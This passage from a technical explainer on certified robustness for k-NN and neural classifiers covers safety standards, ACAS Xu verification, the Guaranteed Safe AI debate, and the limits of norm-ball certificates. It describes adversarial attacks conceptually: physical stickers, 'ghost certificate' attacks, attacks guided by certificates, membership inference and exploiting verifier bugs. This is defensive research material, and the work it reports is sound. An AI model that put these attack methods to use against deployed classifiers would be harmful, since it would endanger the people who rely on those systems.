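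Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through such an argument for a neural network that detects traffic signs. Hawkins starts from the number of stop signs a vehicle can acceptably miss in 1,000 miles, and uses this and the vehicle's design to derive a requirement to detect stop signs correctly in 95 per cent of video frames within 80 metres. Hawkins then translates this and the other safety requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a combined measure of missed signs, false detections and position errors. The network has to reach that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and other conditions.

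Hawkins tests for fog with DeepCert, which provides both test results and formal verification. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This result supports the safety argument only if artificial haze at that level is at least as difficult as the worst fog the vehicle will drive in. The mixer's argument likewise depends on whether a tolerance of 0.2 covers real interference.

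Unlike these standards, the EU AI Act is binding. Its *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Developers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article does not mention formal proof, but it lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so a regulator might give the mixer's fallback as much weight as its certificates.

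These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Aviation and machinery follow their own laws. If the mixer's classifier counts as high-risk, new rules under the machinery regulation will impose equivalent requirements on it. Those new rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

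Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities have a separate deadline. A k-NN developer would need legal advice on whether replacing the stored examples counts as a significant design change.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard on cybersecurity, went out for comment in May 2026. Work on a European standard for accuracy began only in August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Without finished standards, developers have little guidance on what certified accuracy or radius would be "appropriate".

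| Document | Applies to k-NN? | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard on formal methods | No | Central, but the standard is voluntary |
| EASA guidance and ForMuLA | Yes | Possible way to meet some objectives |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Yes, judging by its title | Not final |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes | Usable as evidence |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Yes, if the system is high-risk | Not mentioned |

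### What verification settled for ACAS Xu

There appears to be no public record of a k-NN classifier in service whose safety case relies on a robustness certificate. The best-known verification of a safety-critical classifier concerns neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looks up its advice in a table of about 2 GB. Researchers proposed replacing the table with 45 small networks, each for a different combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its output is either "clear of conflict" or one of four kinds of turn.

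Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One is that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the unmanned aircraft. They proved for 42 networks that this holds for every input in that box. Another is that when the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network either repeats that advice or chooses "clear of conflict". They found an input for which it did neither.

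The successful proof does little to show whether the aircraft avoid each other. In that box, the two aircraft approach at a combined speed of about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. If they are at the same height, no turn could separate them in time. The proof also does not show that the network chooses the right turn.

To find out whether the advice prevents collisions, researchers have to simulate or verify a whole encounter, in which every turn changes the next inputs. Bak and Tran did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies in a straight line, they found encounters that ended in a collision.

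The networks were an early prototype, so this result does not show that operational versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe. The problem remains a useful test for new methods, and EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists ACAS Xu as one of three use cases in a later research project on approving machine learning. For the mixer, the lesson is that in step 1 the developer has to check how the controller, backup sensor and heater behave over several hours, because a correct label at one check does not prove that the liquid stays cool.

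### The dispute over guarantees for general AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a much broader use of such arguments in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

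The mixer has a simple world model, specification and verifier. The world model includes the tolerance for measurement errors, the specification is that the label must not change within that tolerance, and the verifier checks the classifier. For a general AI system, the world model might have to include computer networks, laboratories and people.

The main argument for the proposal is that tests cannot cover every situation a general AI system will meet. A single failure of a very capable system could be catastrophic, so developers may not get a chance to learn from it. The proposal does not require absolute certainty, so a proof could, for example, show that the probability of a harmful outcome stays below a stated limit.

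Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that mathematical proofs are about symbols, whereas the threats that matter most occur in the physical world. To prove that an AI system will not cause physical harm, developers would need an accurate model of the relevant part of the world and precise measurements of its present state. Dickson considers this unrealistic for most serious threats. He also points out that a proof about a machine's design is of little use unless someone inspects the machine to confirm that it matches.

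Nora Ammann, who helped write the original proposal, answered such criticism in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a world model can be useful without being complete. It can represent what its builders do not know as uncertainty, which the resulting guarantee can allow for. Engineers already do this when they design a bridge for a heavier load than they expect it to carry.

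A cautious model does not have to be perfect, but it may certify very little. The triangle inequality also certified too small a radius in the four-point example, but a developer could accept that loss. For a general AI system, a model that allows for everything its builders do not know might rule out harm for very few actions, and the system would then have to refuse nearly every task. Faster automated proving would speed up the verifier, but it would not supply the missing knowledge about the world.

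The proposal is more promising for narrow tasks whose effects people can list and measure. Developers can also verify each output instead of the whole AI system, just as the mixer checks each label before accepting it. For example, an AI system could write a control program for the mixer, and a verifier could check that the program never turns on the heater above a set temperature. Dickson's objection is much harder to answer for a general assistant, because nobody has a mathematical definition of harm that covers everything users might do with its answers.

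## Attacks and failures the certificate does not cover

The mixer's certificate covers electrical interference, whose size an engineer can measure. An attacker, however, may have no reason to keep changes to the input small. To judge how well a certificate protects against attackers, a developer has to ask what they can alter and what they need to preserve.

### What attackers need to preserve

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that research on small-norm changes addressed few real security problems. They grouped attackers by the kind of input that would serve each attacker's purpose.

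| What the attacker's input has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Look identical to a given original | None that they found convincing |
| Keep the content of a given original | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Look like a genuine input | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Carry a certain kind of content | Sending spam or working malware |
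| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Only the top row resembles a norm ball. Pirates crop a video or film it from a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to.

Attackers also have easier options than fooling a classifier with tiny changes, and a larger certified radius would not prevent these. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. A motorist who wants to avoid speeding fines can buy a clear spray meant to overexpose photographs of the number plate.

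### Evidence from practice

Later evidence mostly supports this criticism. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares research on attacks with practice and concludes that actual attackers use simple tactics. Its material includes 100 "evasive" phishing pages and entries to a 2021 anti-phishing contest. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) notes a "striking absence" of documented cases where criminals harmed a deployed system with gradient-based attacks, which use a model's derivatives to find a small perturbation that changes the label. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly reports that the most practical attacks on network intrusion detection software are blind changes that require no knowledge of the model.

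Many entries in published lists of real-world attacks are less alarming than they look. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue. It discounts some because, for example, academics carried out the attack without malice, or the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. A lack of reports is weak evidence that attacks are rare, since companies may not notice attacks or may keep them secret. Still, attackers have little reason to compute an attack by solving a quadratic program when a simpler method, such as misspelling a word, would work.

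Limited access is another obstacle to attacks. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Outsiders could access both the model and its inputs in 4.1 per cent of cases, and could submit inputs without access to the model in 34.6 per cent. The paper also compared published attacks that work without access to the model, most of which need at least 100 queries. About 16 per cent of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries, a similar share allowed unlimited queries, and few allowed anything in between.

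Access to a k-NN model means access to its stored examples, which the exact attack on 1-NN requires. An outsider will rarely have them unless the data are public. Measurement error is therefore usually the strongest reason to certify a k-NN classifier, because it occurs every day, even when nobody is attacking the system.

### How large ordinary changes are

Many changes that a person would barely notice are far larger than typical certified radii. Suppose an MNIST image contains a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and three pixels wide, with brightness 0.5, 1 and 0.5 across its width. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right changes four pixels in each row by 0.5, so the l2 size of the change is √(80 × 0.25), or 4.47.

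| Change to a 28 × 28 image | l2 size | l∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| Move the stroke one pixel sideways | 4.47 | 0.5 |
| Make every pixel 0.1 brighter | 2.80 | 0.1 |
| Put a white 5 × 5 sticker on a black area | 5.00 | 1.0 |

The mean exact l2 radius in the 1-NN tests by Wang and colleagues was 1.491, so all three changes would take a typical image outside its certified ball. Only the change in brightness fits within the usual l∞ radius of 0.1. An image outside its certified ball may keep its label, but the certificate does not guarantee that it will.

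The mismatch is greater for colour photographs. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, compare the best certified networks at an l2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. Raising every colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by one level out of 255 moves it an l2 distance of 0.22, which is outside that radius.

A larger radius would not solve this. Moving the stroke changes the image by 0.5 in l∞ distance, but the distance between MNIST's classes limits the radius to 0.369. A ball large enough to contain every harmless shift would also contain images of other digits.

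Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a network trained to resist l∞ changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST. Other researchers had tried many times to break the network within that limit and failed. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background around each digit, its accuracy fell to zero. They also drew randomly placed lines across the images, without using any knowledge of the network, and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

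Attacks that use physical objects are even harder to describe with a norm. Researchers have fooled face recognition with specially made glasses and used stickers to make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A sticker's effect on the pixels changes with the camera's distance and angle and with the light.

### Certificates for wider perturbation sets

A perturbation set can be something other than a ball around the pixel values. Mangal and colleagues cite work on neural networks that limits the angle of a rotation instead, and the methods they cite also cover other geometric transformations. The k-NN verifiers described earlier handle balls, boxes, combinations of categories, and features that can take any value. With some extra work, a developer can use them to certify several of the changes above.

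A sticker in a known position is the easiest case. The pixels under it can take any value from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed, so the perturbation set is a box. NAVe can check that box for any k. For 1-NN, the linear program for l∞ changes can also check it if the developer sets the covered pixels to 0.5 with a tolerance of 0.5 and gives the other pixels zero tolerance. If the sticker could be anywhere, the developer has to repeat the check for each position, and a 5 × 5 sticker has 576 possible positions in an MNIST image.

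Some stickers cannot change a k-NN label, a general protection that neural networks lack. Squared Euclidean distance is a sum over pixels, so if two stored images have the same value at a pixel, changing that pixel in the input changes both squared distances by the same amount and cannot change which image is nearer. If every stored digit is black in one corner, an attacker can paint that corner white without changing any label, even though the l2 size of the change may be 5.

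Shifts and rotations take more work. Whole-pixel shifts of up to one pixel in each direction give nine images, and the developer can certify a small ball around each. Rotation is continuous, but overlapping balls can cover a range of angles. Suppose the developer has proved that rotating the image changes it by at most 0.8 in l2 per degree, including for fractions of a degree. If the exact 1-NN radius is more than 0.4 at every whole degree from −10 to 10, and all 21 labels agree, the label is constant over the whole range, because every rotated image is within half a degree of a certified one. The developer has to prove the 0.8 limit for the rotation software in use, since a guessed value could leave gaps between the balls.

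Text and program code need another measure of distance. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) mentions certificates for sequence classifiers based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. For 1-NN with edit distance, the triangle inequality is enough to give a certificate. If the nearest stored sequence is 10 edits from the input and the nearest of any other class is 31 edits away, up to 10 edits cannot change the label. That might cover typing errors, but not malware, whose author can add thousands of useless instructions without affecting what the program does.

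### Inputs the attacker writes from scratch

A certificate for a test input covers only the inputs near it, and an attacker can submit a different one. In the simplest case, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits an ordinary, unmodified input and hopes it will be misclassified. In the earlier example, the classifier got 40 of 1,000 test inputs wrong, so an attacker who submits fresh inputs of the same kind needs an average of 25 attempts to get a wrong label. If the system accepts only certified labels, the average rises to 40, because only 25 of the 1,000 inputs received a wrong label that could be certified.

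Some methods of increasing certified radii make it easier for an attacker to find naturally misclassified inputs. Pruning the Fourclass dataset tripled the mean 1-NN radius but reduced accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent. An attacker who had little chance of finding such an input before pruning would need about four attempts afterwards.

A developer can respond by certifying the set of inputs that would be useful to an attacker, instead of a ball around an existing input. Suppose a bank uses 1-NN to detect fraudulent payments. It divides the age of the account by 10 months and the amount by £100, and stores two examples:

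| Stored payment | Account age | Amount | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 month | £900 | Fraud |
| Q | 60 months | £40 | Genuine |

A thief with a two-month-old account can choose any amount. The classifier accepts payments below about £274, which are nearer to Q, and flags larger ones, which are nearer to P. The bank can therefore prove that the classifier flags every payment between £300 and £5,000 from this account, including payments no customer has ever made. Flagging these payments limits how much the thief can take at once, but the thief can still make many small payments.

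With more features, the bank has to let every feature the thief controls, such as the time and the recipient, vary over its full range. The proof then succeeds only if the remaining features are a sufficient reason for the label, a condition that the algorithm of Barceló and colleagues can check. If the thief controls every informative feature, the bank cannot certify the label and needs information that the thief cannot choose.

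### Wrong labels with large certificates

Certifying every live input stops only attackers who move an input by no more than the certified radius. An attacker who moves it further can push it well past the decision boundary into the other class, where it gets a valid certificate for the wrong label.

In the four-point example, z = (0, 0) has label A and an exact radius of 0.707. An attacker who moves it to (2, 0) gets label B with a larger radius, 1.118. Someone who treated the radius as a measure of trust would therefore trust the wrong label more than the right one.

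Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that this can happen with images that still look natural. They made changes that were large in norm but smooth and hard to see, and chose them so that the network would give the same wrong label to all nearby images. The table compares the mean certified radii of the altered and unaltered images at different settings of the certification method's noise level.

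| Images | Noise level | Unaltered | Altered and misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, rejecting inputs with small radii would have removed more genuine images than altered ones. On ImageNet, this rule would have helped at the two higher noise levels, but it would still have made many mistakes because the radii vary so much from image to image.

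In November 2025, Vo, Haq and colleagues reported in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* that much smaller changes could produce the same result on ImageNet. In one example, a change of l2 size 4 gave an image a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.23, while the original image had a radius of 0.40. The change was ten times the original radius, yet spread evenly over a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, it would move each value by only about 1 per cent of its range. Vo and colleagues stress that the certificates remain technically valid.

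Both studies tested attacks on neural networks, not k-NN. The principle also applies to k-NN, because any input well inside the wrong region gets a large certified radius. If an attacker controls the features in tabular data, they can copy a stored record of the desired class. Copying a stored image of a 9 would not work as an attack, because a person would also see a 9. It is an open question how often an attacker could push a natural-looking image deep into the wrong region of a k-NN classifier.

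Certificates can also help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen et al., 2023) describes an attack that uses a network's certified radii to decide how far to move the input. The attack found the smaller label-changing perturbation 74 per cent more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10 per cent. The danger is more direct for 1-NN because the exact method computes the nearest point on the boundary along with the radius. Cullen and colleagues recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

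A robustness certificate does not prevent an attacker from learning what is in the database, which for k-NN may consist of patients' records. In 37.3 per cent of the cases surveyed by Grosse and colleagues, outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs, which is the access an attacker needs to test whether a particular record was in the training data. Published radii could make such attacks easier, because the boundaries of Voronoi cells lie halfway between stored examples.

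Attackers could also target the verifier. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) found a bug in an earlier tool. Anyone who chose a network's initial weights could exploit the bug to obtain certificates for inputs that were not robust, then post the network online and advertise it as robust. Rounding errors can also produce false certificates.

### Is certifying norm balls worthwhile?

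Mangal and colleagues defend norm-ball certification but concede that its practical impact is unclear and that few developers have adopted it. Critics object that it addresses the wrong threat. Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement, because a classifier that fails on changes nobody can see is unlikely to handle larger ones. They add that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person". Using a second model as the judge would not help, since an attacker could fool both models together.

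The reply is convincing about definitions, but the minimum requirement is weaker than it sounds. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that training against norm-bounded changes also helps against other kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues cite evidence that it does not, and their background attack is a clear example. A developer who expects rotated inputs should certify or test the classifier's robustness to rotation.

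A second complaint is that certifiable classifiers make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Mangal and colleagues answer that when the classes are well separated, there is a classifier that is accurate, robust and easy to certify. They admit that it may be hard to learn, so a developer cannot use the proof to predict how much accuracy will be lost on a particular dataset.

Whether a loss is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. For l∞ changes of up to 0.1 on MNIST, the error rates given earlier imply that 1-NN makes fewer mistakes than a conventionally trained network only if attackers alter more than about 4 per cent of all inputs. Networks with certified training make fewer mistakes than 1-NN at any attack rate. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison between two networks, where the more robust one was better only if at least 7.1 per cent of inputs came from attackers.

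Critics also say that certification does not scale. Mangal and colleagues report that verifying a small network after training could take up to five minutes per image and still leave a fifth of the cases unsettled. They instead train networks with a small Lipschitz constant, so that certifying an input takes little more than a division. This approach has made certification possible on ImageNet, although only at small radii. Exact 1-NN radii need no special training, but they are of little use for complex photographs because Euclidean 1-NN classifies them too inaccurately.

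The best argument for certification is that it ends the cycle in which researchers propose a defence and others break it. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that turned out to be less robust than their inventors had reported. Scionis and colleagues point out that a defence may score well only because the attack was weak, so testing with attacks alone cannot end the cycle. A correct certificate holds against every attack within its perturbation set, including attacks not yet invented.

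Cullen and colleagues respond that an attacker needs only one method outside the perturbation set. They fear that the word "guarantee" will lead buyers to neglect other protection, a result they call "security theater". They accept the counter-argument that partial protection is better than none, but worry that people will mistake it for complete protection.

Both sides agree on what a certificate proves and disagree mainly about how people will use it. Certification is worthwhile when the developer can measure a physical or financial limit on the change, as with the mixer's sensor. It is a poor basis for a general claim that a system is "secure against attack". A developer who states the perturbation set next to every certified figure avoids most of the danger that Cullen and colleagues describe.

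### Which threats a k-NN certificate covers

| Threat | Status | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement errors within the stated tolerances | Covered | The verifier is sound and the tolerances form the perturbation set |
| Any attack that stays within the certified ball, whatever method finds it | Covered | The proof does not depend on how the attacker searches |
| Small changes measured in a different norm | Covered under a further assumption | The developer converts the radius or certifies again |
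| A sticker of limited size | Covered under a further assumption | The verifier checks a box for every possible position |
| Small shifts and rotations | Covered under a further assumption | Certified balls cover the whole range, with a proven limit on the change between them |
| A few edits to a text or sequence | Covered under a further assumption | The classifier uses edit distance |
| A new record that the attacker only partly controls | Covered under a further assumption | The other features determine the label |
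| Poisoned training data | Covered under a further assumption | A separate certificate limits the number or size of the edits |
| Rounding errors and missed neighbours | Covered under a further assumption | The radius includes a proven allowance for them |
| An input the attacker can write freely | Not covered | No certified region limits the choice |
| A stable but wrong label | Not covered | The proof does not use the correct label |
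| A radius so large that the correct label changes inside it | Not covered | The proof then guarantees a mistake |
| Deliberately caused abstentions | Not covered | The system stays safe only if the fallback can handle the load |
| Theft of the stored records | Not covered | Robustness does not provide confidentiality |
| Removing the sign, sensor or camera | Not covered | The attack bypasses the classifier |
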